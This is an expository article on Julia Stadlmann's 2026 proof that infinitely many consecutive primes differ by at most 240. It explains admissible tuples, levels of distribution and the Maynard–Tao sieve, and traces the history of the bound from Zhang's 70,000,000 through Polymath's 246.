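# Stadlmann's 2026 prime gap bound of 240 and how its proof works

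## What did Stadlmann prove?

A prime gap is the difference between two consecutive prime numbers. The gap between 7 and 11 is 4, for example, and the gap between 89 and 97 is 8. Gaps grow on average as the numbers grow, but some large primes are still only 2 apart, such as 1,000,037 and 1,000,039. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. It was still unproven when Julia Stadlmann's paper appeared, but since 2013 number theorists have been able to prove a weaker statement, that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most some fixed number larger than 2. Much of the work since then has gone into reducing that number.

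Stadlmann improved the earlier bound by proving that H_1 ≤ 240, where H_1 is the smallest number that occurs infinitely often as a gap between consecutive primes. (Formally, if we write p_n for the n-th prime, H_1 is the limit inferior of the gaps p_(n+1) − p_n.) In this notation, the twin prime conjecture is that H_1 = 2.

MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* dates the paper 31 August 2026. The previous record, 246, had stood since 2014, when Polymath8, a public online collaboration of mathematicians, reached it after a rapid series of improvements on Yitang Zhang's original bound of 70,000,000. Three days after Stadlmann's paper, Charton, Hong and colleagues built on her work to reach 212 in *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*. Papers from the same week give 236 and 186.

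According to her staff page, Stadlmann was a J.L. Doob Research Assistant Professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) in May 2026. Before that, she earned her doctorate at Oxford under James Maynard, one of the main figures in the study of prime gaps, and spent a year as a postdoc at Stanford.

### What the inequality means

Stadlmann proved that beyond any point on the number line, there are two consecutive primes that differ by at most 240. Morrison's *Bounded gaps between primes* states the older theorem in a similar form for users of the proof checker Lean. It says that for every number n, there are two different primes p and q, both at least n, that differ by at most 246. Stadlmann's theorem replaces 246 with 240. The Lean statement doesn't need to require that p and q be consecutive, because if there are other primes between them, the gaps between consecutive primes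 are even smaller.

The result is more surprising for larger numbers, because primes get further apart on average. The average gap between primes near x is about log x, the natural logarithm, according to *Small gaps between prime numbers*. Near one million that is about 14. The average reaches 240 only for numbers of around 105 digits, so a gap of 240 or less is ordinary below that size. Among numbers with a thousand digits the average gap is about 2,300, and among numbers with a million digits it is about 2.3 million. The theorem guarantees that pairs of primes within 240 of each other keep occurring however large the numbers get.

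The bound does not limit prime gaps in general. *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) gives the classical argument that gaps can be arbitrarily long. The n consecutive numbers from (n+1)! + 2 to (n+1)! + (n+1) are all composite, since 2 divides the first, 3 the second, and so on. With n = 5 these are the numbers from 722 to 726. Some gaps also exceed the average gap for primes of their size by any given factor, a theorem that *Large gaps between consecutive prime numbers* (2014) credits to Westzynthius in 1931. Very short and very long gaps therefore both occur infinitely often, and H_1 concerns only the short ones.

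The theorem also does not identify which gap occurs infinitely often. Apart from the single gap of 1 between 2 and 3, every prime gap is even, which leaves 120 candidates from 2 to 240. If each of them occurred only finitely often, there would be only finitely many gaps of 240 or less, so at least one must occur infinitely often. It could be any of the 120, and MathWorld makes the same point about the candidates up to 246. Lowering the bound from 246 to 240 shortens the list that must contain a recurring gap, but it does not rule out 242, 244 or 246 as recurring gaps. Number theorists expect every even number to recur.

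### Admissible tuples and the number 240

The number 240 comes from a problem about patterns of whole numbers that is unrelated to the difficult part of the proof.

Adding the same integer n to each member of a list of k distinct integers can produce k primes. For the list (0, 2, 6), n = 11 gives 11, 13, 17, and n = 41 gives 41, 43, 47. The members of the list (0, 2, 4), however, leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 on division by 3. These are all the possible remainders, so for every n, one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is a multiple of 3. All three can be prime only when that multiple is 3 itself, as in 3, 5, 7.

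A k-tuple is *admissible* if it avoids this obstruction, meaning that for every prime p, its members miss at least one remainder on division by p. The tuple (0, 2, 6) is admissible. Its members are all even, so they miss remainder 1 on division by 2. On division by 3 they leave remainders 0, 2 and 0, so they miss 1. Larger primes need no check, because three numbers cannot cover five or more remainders. Similarly, a tuple with 49 members needs checking only against the fifteen primes up to 47.

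Number theorists believe that every admissible tuple has infinitely many positions at which all its members are prime. The present method is far from proving this, but two primes at a time are enough to bound gaps. Suppose one can prove, for some k, that every admissible k-tuple contains at least two primes at infinitely many positions. Let H(k) be the difference between the largest and smallest members of the narrowest admissible k-tuple. At infinitely many positions, this tuple contains two primes at most H(k) apart, so H_1 ≤ H(k). For this reason, Polymath8's project home page, *Bounded gaps between primes*, tracked records for k and for the gap separately.

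For small k one can find H(k) by hand:

| k | A narrowest admissible tuple | H(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 2, 6) | 6 |
| 4 | (0, 2, 6, 8) | 8 |
| 5 | (0, 2, 6, 8, 12) | 12 |

A proof for k = 2 would settle the twin prime conjecture. For larger k, any k consecutive primes greater than k form an admissible tuple, though rarely the narrowest one. No prime up to k divides any of them, so none of them leaves remainder 0 when divided by such a prime. For k = 49, the primes from 53 to 311 form such a tuple, with width 258. The narrowest admissible tuple with 49 members has width H(49) = 240, and the narrowest with 50 members has width H(50) = 246.

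Polymath had proved the two-primes statement for k = 50. Stadlmann proved it for k = 49, which lowers the bound from 246 to 240. This method cannot give a smaller improvement. H(k) increases with k, because deleting the last member of an admissible tuple leaves a narrower one with one fewer member, so no k has H(k) equal to 242 or 244. The bound is 240 whether a proof reaches k = 49 narrowly or with a large margin.

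The tuples also explain why the theorem does not identify the gap that recurs. Forty-nine positions form 1,176 pairs, and the argument shows only that both positions in some pair are prime at the same time.

### Primes and remainders

The proof that 49 members suffice requires detailed information about how evenly the primes are distributed among the remainders when divided by a number q, called the *modulus*. When q = 10, the remainder is the last digit, and the primes below 100 are distributed as follows.

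| Last digit | Primes below 100 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11, 31, 41, 61, 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 3, 13, 23, 43, 53, 73, 83 | 7 |
| 7 | 7, 17, 37, 47, 67, 97 | 6 |
| 9 | 19, 29, 59, 79, 89 | 5 |

The remaining two primes, 2 and 5, share a factor with 10, and each is the only prime with its last digit. Let φ(q) be the number of remainders modulo q that share no factor with q, so that φ(10) = 4, and let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. Stadlmann (2024) says in *Primes in arithmetic progressions to smooth moduli* that each of these remainders should account for about π(x)/φ(q) of the primes up to x. Here the expected count is 25/4 = 6.25, and the largest difference from it is 1.25.

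Remainders matter for prime gaps because the proof uses a sieve, which estimates how likely the numbers n + h_1, n + h_2 and so on are to be prime by looking at their divisors. This requires counting how often n + h_1 is prime while a number d divides n + h_2, which is the same as counting the primes that leave remainder h_1 − h_2 on division by d. For example, 7 divides p + 2 exactly when the prime p leaves remainder 5 on division by 7. Below 100 this happens for 5, 19, 47, 61 and 89. The larger the moduli for which the fair-share estimate is reliable, the more divisors the sieve can use.

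Whether a number counts as large depends on the height x at which one looks for primes. We write each number as x^t and call the exponent t its *log-size*. At x = 10^12, one thousand has log-size 1/4 and one million has log-size 1/2. Multiplying numbers adds their log-sizes, so their product, one billion, has log-size 3/4. Most of the conditions in Stadlmann's proof are inequalities between sums of log-sizes.

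For a single large modulus, good estimates are very hard to prove. On average over many moduli they are much easier, and an average is what a sieve needs. Let π(x; q, a) be the number of primes up to x that leave remainder a on division by q. The primes have *level of distribution* θ if, for every A > 0 and ε > 0, there is a constant C such that for all large x

Σ (over q ≤ x^(θ−ε)) max_a |π(x; q, a) − π(x)/φ(q)| ≤ C · x/(log x)^A,

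where a runs over the remainders sharing no factor with q. *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes* (2014) builds its account of small gaps on the same notion. The left side takes the worst miss for each modulus and adds up the misses. If one adds up the fair shares themselves, one for each modulus, the total is of the order of x. The inequality therefore bounds the combined error by a vanishing fraction of that total, smaller by any power of log x one cares to name.

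For example, when x = 100 and the moduli run up to 10, which is 100^(1/2), the worst misses are 0 for q = 1, 1 for q = 2, 1.5 for q = 3, and so on through the 1.25 found above for q = 10. They add up to about 11.6, or a little over one prime per modulus. This single example proves nothing about a limit, because the definition requires controlling this kind of sum for every large x.

The *Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem* of 1965 gives the primes level of distribution 1/2, so a sieve can use any moduli below x^(1/2), however they factor. The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture would extend this to every level θ below 1, but the known results beyond 1/2 that matter for prime gaps have extra conditions, usually a restriction on how the moduli factor.

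The standard restriction is smoothness. A number is *x^δ-smooth* if it has no prime factor of size x^δ or more. With x = 10^12 and δ = 1/12, the cut-off x^δ is 10, so 2,520 = 2^3 · 3^2 · 5 · 7 is smooth and 22 = 2 · 11 is not. Stadlmann uses δ = 0.028. A smooth number of log-size 1/2 then has at least 18 prime factors, counted with repetition, since each contributes less than 0.028. If these factors are multiplied together one at a time, the log-size of the running product rises in steps shorter than 0.028. For any target log-size up to that of the whole number, some partial product therefore comes within 0.028 of it. This means one can write the modulus as a product of two factors of nearly any chosen sizes, which lets the estimates reach past x^(1/2).

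Zhang relied on smooth moduli in the first proof of bounded gaps. Polymath raised the exponent of distribution for these moduli to 1/2 + 7/300, about 0.5233, and Stadlmann (2023) raised it to 1/2 + 1/40 = 0.525. She used that estimate to bound the length of intervals that contain many primes, not to lower H_1, and the record bound of 246 stood for another three years.

### The parts of the proof

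The new proof combines the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, which applies to arbitrary moduli below x^(1/2), with the newer estimates for moduli above x^(1/2).

The proof uses the same type of sieve as Maynard and Polymath. It gives each n between x and 2x a non-negative weight, built from divisors of the 49 numbers n + h_1, …, n + h_49 and designed to be large where several of them are likely to be prime. The next step is to calculate the weighted average of how many of the 49 numbers are prime. If it exceeds 1, at least two of them must be prime for some n. The argument gives such a pair between roughly x and 2x for every sufficiently large x, which is slightly stronger than the theorem itself.

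The weights are determined by a function of 49 variables, each representing the log-size of a divisor of one of the 49 numbers. Stadlmann's main choice is the region where this function may be nonzero. A larger region allows better weights but brings in more moduli, and the proof needs to control how primes are distributed in residue classes for all of them. In her region the moduli run up to x^0.506, slightly beyond x^(1/2). She limits the combined log-size of the divisors that exceed x^δ so that any modulus beyond x^(1/2) has a large smooth factor.

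The published estimates did not cover moduli that have a large smooth factor but are not necessarily smooth. Stadlmann went through more than 50 pages of proofs by Polymath, by Roger Baker and Alastair Irving, and by herself, and changed the few steps that require a stronger property than the new moduli have.

The weighted average reduces to a ratio of integrals in 49 variables over the new region, and the remaining step is to find a function that makes this ratio greater than 1. Stadlmann searched among combinations of symmetric polynomials. Ordinary symbolic integration software could not handle so many variables, so she wrote a program that converts the integrals into recursions and matrix multiplications and computes their exact values. She used it to find such a function for k = 49.

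## How did the bound fall from 70,000,000 to 246?

Every bound on H_1 from Zhang's to Stadlmann's comes from a method that Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım introduced in 2005. The method requires the weighted average number of primes among n + h_1, …, n + h_k, described above, to exceed 1. Over the next nine years mathematicians raised this average by proving more about how primes are distributed among remainders and by finding better weights. New distribution estimates gave the first proof of bounded gaps in 2013. The proof of 246 a year later used better weights and the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965 instead of the new estimates.

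### Gaps far below the average

Before 2005, number theorists measured progress on small gaps by comparing them with the average gap, log p. Some gaps must be no longer than roughly the average, so the starting ratio was 1. In 1940, Paul Erdős proved a ratio below 1 but didn't give a specific number. Enrico Bombieri and Harold Davenport reached 1/2 in 1965, and Helmut Maier reached 0.2484 in 1988.

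Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım brought the ratio down to 0 in *Primes in Tuples I*. For any fraction, however small, infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are closer together than that fraction of the average gap. This is weaker than a bound on H_1 because the average gap grows without limit.

They also worked out what a fixed bound would take. If the primes have any level of distribution θ above 1/2, then for some k every admissible k-tuple contains two primes infinitely often. The threshold of 1/2 comes from their formula for the weighted average, which one can write as

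2θ · (1 − 1/(2ℓ + 2)) · k/(k + 2ℓ + 1).

Here ℓ is a whole number chosen when setting up the weights. The two factors after 2θ are always below 1, but both approach 1 as ℓ and k/ℓ grow. The average can therefore approach 2θ without reaching it. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem provides θ = 1/2, so the limit is exactly 1 and the method just fails.

Goldston and colleagues introduced the parameter ℓ. Earlier weights corresponded to ℓ = 0, for which the average stays below θ, so they would have failed even if the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture were true. The new weights allow up to ℓ extra prime factors among the k numbers, which doubled the limit on the average.

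They said their theorem seemed to be "within a hair's breadth" of bounded gaps, but they expected any improvement on the level 1/2 to be very hard. Even the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that controls primes in arithmetic progressions, does not give a level above 1/2. They also asked whether a more efficient argument could avoid the barrier at 1/2, and whether it was possible to find three primes in a tuple, which their own method could not do under any assumption about the level.

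### Zhang gets past 1/2

In the 1980s Étienne Fouvry, Henryk Iwaniec, Bombieri and John Friedlander had already proved several estimates beyond 1/2, with levels as high as 4/7. But these estimates concern primes that leave the same remainder as one fixed integer a, whatever the modulus, and the prime gap method needs remainders that vary.

The tuple (0, 2, 6) shows why. If p is a prime such that 5 divides p + 2 and 7 divides p + 6, then p leaves remainder 8 on division by 35, as 43 does. If instead 7 divides p + 2 and 5 divides p + 6, the remainder is 19. The sieve has to count both kinds of prime. A modulus with many prime factors has many such combinations, and no single integer a covers them all.

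Yitang Zhang solved this by giving up most of the moduli. Yoichi Motohashi and Pintz had already noticed that an estimate for smooth moduli would be enough if it allowed varying remainders. Zhang proved such an estimate in 2013, with level 1/2 + 1/584. In *New equidistribution estimates of Zhang type* (2014), Polymath attributes part of Zhang's success to avoiding the spectral theory of automorphic forms. That theory was a key tool in some of the earlier work and one reason that work was limited to a fixed remainder.

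Zhang's level exceeded 1/2 by only 1/584, so he needed a large tuple. By the formula above, a level of 1/2 + e requires a tuple with about 1/e² members, which is about 341,000 for e = 1/584. Zhang's argument was less efficient, and he took k = 3,500,000. His tuple was a block of consecutive primes with a width below 70,000,000. He remarked that the result was not optimal and left it to others to improve.

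### From 70,000,000 to 4,680

Others began lowering the bound within a week. At first they kept k at 3,500,000 and only looked for a narrower tuple. Mark Lewko replaced one crude inequality and got 63,374,611, Tim Trudgian got 59,874,594, and on 30 May Scott Morrison got 59,470,640 with some computer help. The comments under Morrison's blog post turned into the Polymath8 project, organised by Terence Tao. Narrower tuples could lower the bound only a little further, since blocks of consecutive primes are already fairly narrow for their length.

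Reducing k helped far more. According to the project's wiki, Morrison had k down to 341,640 by 3 June, which is the value that the 2005 formula gives for Zhang's level. Two days later the project switched to the best possible weights of the same general type, which involve a Bessel function, and reached k = 34,429 and a bound of about 388,000. (The project later learned that others had solved this optimisation problem before Zhang's paper.) These reductions used Zhang's estimate exactly as he had proved it, so the k he deduced from it was about 100 times larger than necessary.

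From then on the project also had to improve the estimate. Some participants improved the separate parts of Zhang's estimate, and others combined them into a new level. The sieve group then turned that level into a value of k, and the tuple group turned k into a bound. In *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a collection of participants' recollections, Tao compared this process to a factory production line. On many days in June the record fell more than once.

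Outside experts also contributed. When k fell to about 6,000, an error term that had been negligible for long tuples began to matter. Pintz removed almost all of it, which brought k down to about 5,000. Fouvry, Emmanuel Kowalski, Philippe Michel and Paul Nelson supplied a simpler and stronger treatment of one part of the estimate.

By the end of July, the level was 1/2 + 7/300, k was 632, and the bound had settled at 4,680. Reaching that level required deep theorems of Pierre Deligne. Without them, according to the project's wiki, k would be 1,788 and the bound 14,994, so the theorems improved the bound by a factor of about three.

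### Maynard's weights

In late October 2013, while the Polymath participants were proofreading, James Maynard announced a bound of 700 and soon lowered it to 600. His proof used none of the ideas Zhang had added to the 2005 method.

Maynard (2013), in *Small gaps between primes*, changed the weights so that they depend on a separate divisor of each of the k numbers, whereas the older weights depended only on a divisor of their product. Atle Selberg had suggested something similar long before, and Goldston and Yıldırım had tried a version that required each divisor to be very small. Maynard removed that restriction. He later recalled that he was revisiting ideas from several months earlier when he saw how to overcome the obstacles that had stopped him.

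With these weights, the average number of primes can be made arbitrarily close to θM_k/2, where M_k depends only on k. For the older weights, the corresponding number is never more than 4, which gives the limit of 2θ found above. Maynard proved that M_k is at least log k − 2 log log k − 2 once k is large, so it grows without limit. Any positive level of distribution θ is therefore enough to find two primes in a sufficiently long tuple, and θ no longer has to exceed 1/2. The same growth gives any chosen number of primes in a long enough tuple, which answers the other question that Goldston and colleagues had left open.

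To get two primes with θ just below 1/2, the method requires M_k > 4. Maynard checked that M_105 > 4, and Thomas Engelsma's table of narrow tuples contained an admissible 105-tuple of width 600. Tao independently found much the same method at about the same time, but without the precise numerical results.

Maynard's paper made part of the Polymath write-up obsolete before the write-up appeared. The project removed the bound of 4,680 from its main results and published the distribution estimates on their own, since they were still the best of their kind. Maynard expected that most of Zhang's ideas, and Polymath's refinements of them, could be combined with his weights to lower the bound of 600 further, but no one improved the bound on H_1 this way until 2026.

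### From 600 to 246

Maynard joined the project for its second phase, Polymath8b. The participants first sped up his computation and ran it on better machines, which lowered the bound from 600 to 300. *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (2014) records that M_54 > 4.00238. Since H(54) = 270, Maynard's weights alone give a bound of 270.

Weights of this form and the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem could not have given 246, which comes from 50-tuples, however good the computation. The method needs M_k to exceed 4, but Polymath also proved that M_k is at most (k/(k − 1)) log k, which is about 3.992 for k = 50.

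The participants got past this limit with an idea from their work on a different problem, a bound that assumes a strong form of the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture. After several weeks of tiny gains on that problem, they found what they called the epsilon trick. It lets the function behind the weights be nonzero on a slightly larger region if the primes are counted only over a slightly smaller one. The gain from the larger region exceeded the loss from the smaller one. With an enlargement of 1/25, the quantity that replaces M_50 is more than 4.0043, which is enough for k = 50 and hence for H_1 ≤ 246.

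| Date | Record holder | k | Bound on H_1 | Information about primes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2013 | Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | Level 1/2 + 1/584, smooth moduli |
| 30 May 2013 | Morrison | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 | Zhang's estimate |
| 3 June 2013 | Morrison | 341,640 | 4,802,222 | Zhang's estimate |
| 5 June 2013 | Polymath8a | 34,429 | 387,974 | Zhang's estimate |
| 23 June 2013 | Polymath8a | 1,466 | 12,006 | Level 1/2 + 1/74, smooth moduli |
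| By October 2013 | Polymath8a | 632 | 4,680 | Level 1/2 + 7/300, moduli that factor conveniently |
| Autumn 2013 | Maynard | 105 | 600 | Bombieri–Vinogradov |
| By May 2014 | Polymath8b | 50 | 246 | Bombieri–Vinogradov |

### Where Zhang's estimates still helped

Maynard also used his weights to prove the first bounds on longer runs of primes. Let H_m be the smallest number that occurs infinitely often as the difference between a prime and the m-th prime after it. H_1 is the case treated so far. Bounding H_m requires m + 1 primes in a tuple, and therefore a weighted average above m. With the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, this means M_k > 4m. Since M_k grows like log k, the tuple needs roughly e^(4m) members, and Maynard's bound on H_m is a constant times m³e^(4m).

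The 4 in the exponent is 2/θ with θ = 1/2, so a higher level θ lowers it. The level 1/2 + 7/300 gives 600/157, or about 3.822, which is the number in the exponent of Polymath's bound.

The new estimates helped here and not with H_1 because their main restriction matters little for long tuples. They require smooth moduli, which forces every divisor in the weights to be smaller than x^δ. Polymath had to trade the size of δ against the level. Allowing divisors up to x^0.01, for instance, lowers the available level from about 0.523 to about 0.517. The log-sizes of all the divisors can add up to only slightly more than 1/4, so in a tuple with 35,410 members (the length Polymath used for three primes) the average share is less than 0.00001, and a cap of 0.01 on each divisor excludes very little.

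In a tuple with 50 members the average share is about 0.005, and good weights also use divisors many times larger than that, so the cap weakens them substantially. Without the cap, the level 1/2 + 7/300 would lower the requirement M_k > 4 to about M_k > 3.822. Since M_k grows roughly like log k, the number of members needed would fall from 54 with the plain weights to about 45. In practice, the loss from the cap outweighs the gain from the higher level when m = 1, as Stadlmann notes in her 2026 paper, but the gain is larger from m = 2 onwards.

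Baker and Irving's *Bounded intervals containing many primes* (2015) lowered the exponent to 3.815. They replaced the primes with a *prime minorant*, a function that is at most 1 at primes and at most 0 everywhere else. Any tuple the sieve finds using a minorant still contains real primes, and one can build the minorant by discarding the contributions that are hardest to distribute evenly. Baker and Irving's minorant reaches a level of about 0.5243, which gives 3.815 only if the minorant's total falls short of the count of primes by less than one part in ten thousand.

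Stadlmann (2023), in *On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes*, then lowered the exponent further with her level of 0.525 for smooth moduli. To prove that level, she used a sum that Polymath had bounded term by term. The level gives an exponent of 3.81 by itself and 3.8075 when combined with a minorant. For m = 10, lowering the exponent from 4 to 3.8075 shrinks the exponential factor about sevenfold.

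Her journal version, which appeared in 2025, also contains new bounds for small m:

| | Polymath's k | Polymath's bound | Stadlmann's k | Stadlmann's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H_2 | 35,410 | 398,130 | 35,265 | 396,504 |
| H_3 | 1,649,821 | 24,797,814 | 1,624,545 | 24,407,016 |
| H_4 | 75,845,707 | 1,431,556,072 | 73,807,570 | 1,391,051,532 |
| H_5 | 3,473,955,908 | 80,550,202,480 | 3,340,375,663 | 77,510,685,234 |

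The improvements range from 0.4 percent for H_2 to almost 4 percent for H_5, so a better estimate made little difference for the shorter tuples.

### Why 246 stood for twelve years

The Polymath participants stopped in May 2014 because, in Tao's account, going below 246 seemed to require enormous amounts of computation. The small margin at k = 50 supports his account, since the quantity there exceeds 4 by only 0.0043. If the quantity changes with k about as log k does, removing one member from the tuple lowers it by about 0.02, nearly five times the margin. Reaching k = 49 with the same ingredients would have required much better functions than the project had found, and it is unclear whether such functions exist.

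The participants had also tried to use their own distribution estimates again, but found this difficult for H_1. Polymath report that every other combination they tried either gave no better number or was too large to compute.

Meanwhile, mathematicians proved new levels of distribution for the primes, some much higher than Polymath's. Stadlmann lists a level of 3/5 by Maynard, which Jared Lichtman raised to 66/107 and Alexandru Pascadi to 5/8. But these three results add up the errors with special coefficients, so positive and negative errors can cancel, while the definition of level of distribution used for prime gaps adds up their absolute values. Maynard also obtained 11/21 with absolute values, for moduli that split into two factors of prescribed maximum sizes, but the constant in that estimate depends on the remainder. Another of his theorems avoids this dependence, but its level is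 less than 1/2 + 1/1000 and its moduli must split into three factors within narrow ranges.

Progress for smooth moduli was steady but small. *Primes in arithmetic progressions to smooth moduli* contains a minorant with level 65/123 (about 0.528), slightly above Stadlmann's. A higher level for smooth moduli did not by itself improve the bound on H_1. Raising the level from 1/2 + 7/300 to 1/2 + 1/40 lowers the requirement on M_k only from 3.822 to 3.810, and the cap on every divisor remains.

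## How can a sieve prove that two primes lie close together?

The method that Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım introduced turns the search for two primes into the calculation of an average. Fix an admissible tuple (h_1, …, h_k). For each whole number n between x and 2x, let P(n) be the number of primes among n + h_1, …, n + h_k, and choose a sieve weight ν(n) that is zero or positive. Then consider the sum

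N = Σ (over x ≤ n ≤ 2x) ν(n) · (P(n) − 1).

A term of this sum can be positive only if P(n) ≥ 2. So if N is positive, the tuple placed at some n contains at least two primes. If N is positive for every large x, this happens for infinitely many n.

Soundararajan (2022), in *The work of James Maynard*, describes the weights as probabilities. If n is chosen at random with probability proportional to ν(n), then N is positive exactly when the expected number of primes in the tuple is more than 1. The survey *Gaps between primes* (2019) calls this a first moment method, meaning that it uses only the mean of P(n). One can calculate the mean by adding the probability that n + h_1 is prime, the probability that n + h_2 is prime, and so on. The method doesn't require an estimate of how often two of the numbers are both prime, which Polymath describe as at least as hard as the twin prime conjecture.

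### A small example

This example uses the tuple (0, 2, 6) and the values of n from 239 to 250. The last three columns give three possible choices of weights.

| n | n, n + 2, n + 6 | P(n) | Equal weights | Odd n only | No multiples of 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | 239, 241, 245 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 241 | 241, 243, 247 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 243 | 243, 245, 249 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 245 | 245, 247, 251 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
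| 247 | 247, 249, 253 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 249 | 249, 251, 255 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| each of the six even n | three even numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of P(n) | | | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| N | | | −7 | −1 | +1 |

Equal weights give a negative sum, even though one of the positions contains two primes. Dropping the even values of n helps but isn't enough. If we also drop every n for which 3 divides one of the three numbers, only 239 and 245 remain, and the average number of primes per position rises to 1.5. One of these two positions must therefore contain at least two primes, though the sum doesn't show which.

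The weights in the last column depend only on divisibility by 2 and 3, so we can choose them without knowing where the primes are. A weight of 1 at 239 and 0 elsewhere would also make N positive, but choosing it would require that knowledge. A useful weight must follow a rule that lets us sum the weights over all n up to 2x, for every large x.

For large x, excluding multiples of 2 and 3 is far from enough. With a 49-tuple and numbers of a thousand digits, equal weights give an average of about 49/2,300, or 0.02, primes. Excluding multiples of any fixed list of small primes multiplies this average by a constant, while the density of the primes keeps falling like 1/log x. The weights must therefore depend on divisors as large as some fixed power of x.

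The proofs still deal with the smallest primes separately, as in the last column of the table. Let W be the product of all primes up to log log log x. Stadlmann uses only those n that leave a fixed remainder b when divided by W, where b is chosen so that no b + h_i shares a factor with W. Such a b exists because the tuple is admissible. In the example, W is 6 and b is 5. The triple logarithm grows so slowly that W is still 1 when x has 700 digits and first reaches 6 when x has about 230 million digits. Maynard remarks that the exact choice of cutoff is unimportant.

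### Weights built from divisors

To deal with larger divisors, the method uses a sum with alternating signs. The Möbius function μ(d) is 1 if d is a product of an even number of different primes (including d = 1), −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if the square of a prime divides d. For a whole number m, let

λ(m) = Σ (over divisors d of m) μ(d) · f(log-size of d),

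where f is a function that falls from 1 at log-size 0 to zero at some cut-off.

For example, if x = 10^12 and f(t) = 1 − 4t for t up to 1/4 and 0 for larger t, then only divisors below 1,000 contribute to the sum.

| m | λ(m) | λ(m)² |
|---|---|---|
| A large prime | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times a large prime | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 101 times a large prime | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 2 times 3 times a large prime | 0 | 0 |
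| A product of two primes above 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

If m has a small prime factor p, most of the sum cancels, because each divisor d without the factor p pairs with the divisor pd, which has nearly the same log-size and the opposite sign. A large prime has no divisor below the cut-off except 1, so nothing cancels. The last row shows that these weights do not distinguish a prime from a product of two large primes, so some of the weight always falls on numbers that are not prime.

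For a tuple, the Maynard–Tao weights use a divisor d_i of each number n + h_i. Let t_i be the log-size of d_i. The weight is

ν(n) = ( Σ μ(d_1) ⋯ μ(d_k) · f(t_1, …, t_k) )²,

where the sum runs over all choices of d_1 dividing n + h_1, d_2 dividing n + h_2, and so on, and f is now a function of k variables. The square guarantees that ν(n) is never negative, which the argument about N requires. The older weights of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım are the special case in which f depends only on the total t_1 + … + t_k.

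### Why the square limits the size of the divisors

Granville (2014), in *Primes in intervals of bounded length*, finds it surprising that arguments about prime gaps use theorems about primes in arithmetic progressions. Multiplying out the square shows which moduli the sieve needs.

Each term of the expanded square contains two lists of divisors, d_1, …, d_k and d'_1, …, d'_k. Both d_i and d'_i have to divide n + h_i, so their least common multiple [d_i, d'_i] divides it too. Suppose the tuple is (0, 2, 6), the first list is (7, 1, 1) and the second is (1, 13, 1). Then 7 divides n and 13 divides n + 2, which happens exactly when n leaves remainder 63 on division by 91. In general, the Chinese remainder theorem combines all the conditions on n into a single remainder modulo

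q = W · [d_1, d'_1] ⋯ [d_k, d'_k].

The proof needs two counts for each such q. The first, used for the total weight, is the number of integers n between x and 2x with the given remainder. This is x/q to within about 1, so the count is reliable for moduli up to almost x.

For the part of the weight that falls on primes, the proof counts the n for which n + h_i is also prime. In the example, n + 6 must be a prime that leaves remainder 69 on division by 91. This count equals the fair share of the primes plus an error. The errors for all the moduli must have a negligible sum, which the level of distribution guarantees. The same modulus can arise from many pairs of lists, so its error may enter the sum many times. On average it enters a power of log x times, and the definition of the level of distribution allows for any such power.

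If f is zero whenever t_1 + … + t_k > c, the product of each list has log-size at most c. The modulus combines two lists, so its log-size can reach 2c (W is too small to matter). The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers moduli up to log-size 1/2, so c can be as large as 1/4, apart from an arbitrarily small margin. At x = 10^12, each list can have a product of up to 1,000, and the moduli can reach 1,000,000. For a general level of distribution θ, the limit on c is θ/2.

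In the basic form of the method, the support is the region where every t_i is at least 0 and t_1 + … + t_k ≤ 1/4. This region is called a simplex, and it is a triangle for k = 2 and a tetrahedron for k = 3.

### The two integrals

It remains to calculate the average for a given f. The case of a single number (k = 1) shows how integrals appear. As x grows, the sum of λ(n)² over n between x and 2x approaches

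(x/log x) · ∫ f'(t)² dt.

The derivative comes from the cancellation described above, in which each small prime factor replaces a value of f by the difference between two nearby values. If n is prime, λ(n) = f(0), so the primes contribute (x/log x) · f(0)². For f(t) = 1 − 4t, the integral is 16 · 1/4 = 4 and f(0)² is 1, so a quarter of the total weight falls on primes for every large x. With equal weights, the share would be 1/log x, which is about 1/28 at x = 10^12 and tends to zero as x grows.

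For k numbers, let F be the function obtained by differentiating f once in each variable, with the sign (−1)^k. Like f, it is zero outside the support. The two integrals are

I = ∫ F(t_1, …, t_k)² dt_1 ⋯ dt_k,

J_i = ∫ ( ∫ F(t_1, …, t_k) dt_i )² (the other k − 1 variables).

The total weight is close to C · I, and the weight of those n for which n + h_i is prime is close to C · J_i, with the same factor C. J_i contains an inner integral because when n + h_i is prime, its only divisor below the cut-off is 1, so t_i = 0. Setting t_i = 0 in f amounts to integrating F over t_i, just as f(0) is the integral of −f' when k = 1.

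The expected number of primes is therefore (J_1 + … + J_k)/I. Polymath proved that nothing is lost by requiring F to be symmetric, which means that reordering the variables does not change its value. All the J_i are then equal to a single number J, and the criterion for two primes becomes

kJ/I > 1,

for some F on the simplex t_1 + … + t_k ≤ 1/4. This is the sieve ratio in Stadlmann's scaling. Her own version also contains two small corrections, because she counts a minorant instead of the primes themselves.

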